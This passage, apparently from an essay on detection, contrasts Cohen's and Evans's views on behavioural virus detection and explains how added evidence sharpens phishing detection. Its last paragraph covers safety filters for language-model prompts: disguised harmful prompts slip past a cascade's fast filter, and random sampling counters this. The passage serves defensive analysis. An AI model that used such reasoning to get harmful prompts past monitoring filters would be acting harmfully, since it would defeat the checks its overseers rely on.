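Cohen argued that detecting viruses by their behaviour is undecidable too, while Evans sees no theoretical reason why a behavioural detector couldn't be perfect. They are describing different tasks. Cohen's detector has to decide whether a program's use of a system service is legitimate, and he points out that a compiler building a new version of itself behaves like a virus under his definition. Evans's detector monitors a running program and stops it when it attempts a forbidden action. It doesn't have to predict what the program will do, so the halting problem doesn't arise. But someone still has to define the forbidden actions without blocking useful ones, which Evans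 considers the main difficulty.

The statistical bound is a reason to use more evidence for each decision, because adding information can increase δ and can never reduce it. Suppose that the distance δ between phishing and honest texts is only 0.10, but 60% of phishing messages and 1% of honest ones link to a website registered in the past week. If a detector also sees the registration date, δ is at least 0.59, and the detector can catch 60% of the phishing at a false positive rate of 1%. Attackers may respond by registering websites earlier, and a real detector also has to learn how to use the extra evidence.

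More computation helps only if the detector uses it on the right inputs. In a cascade, where a fast filter passes only suspicious prompts to a slower one, Ball and colleagues' harmful prompts would reach the slower filter no more often than innocent ones do. Choosing some prompts at random avoids this problem because disguising a prompt doesn't affect its chance of being chosen. If the operator randomly sends one prompt in 20 to a filter that can recognise the attack, an attacker who makes 14 attempts has about a 51% chance of having at least one examined. The attacker may have succeeded by then, so random checks are most useful when the defender can respond to a discovery by closing the account or undoing the damage.
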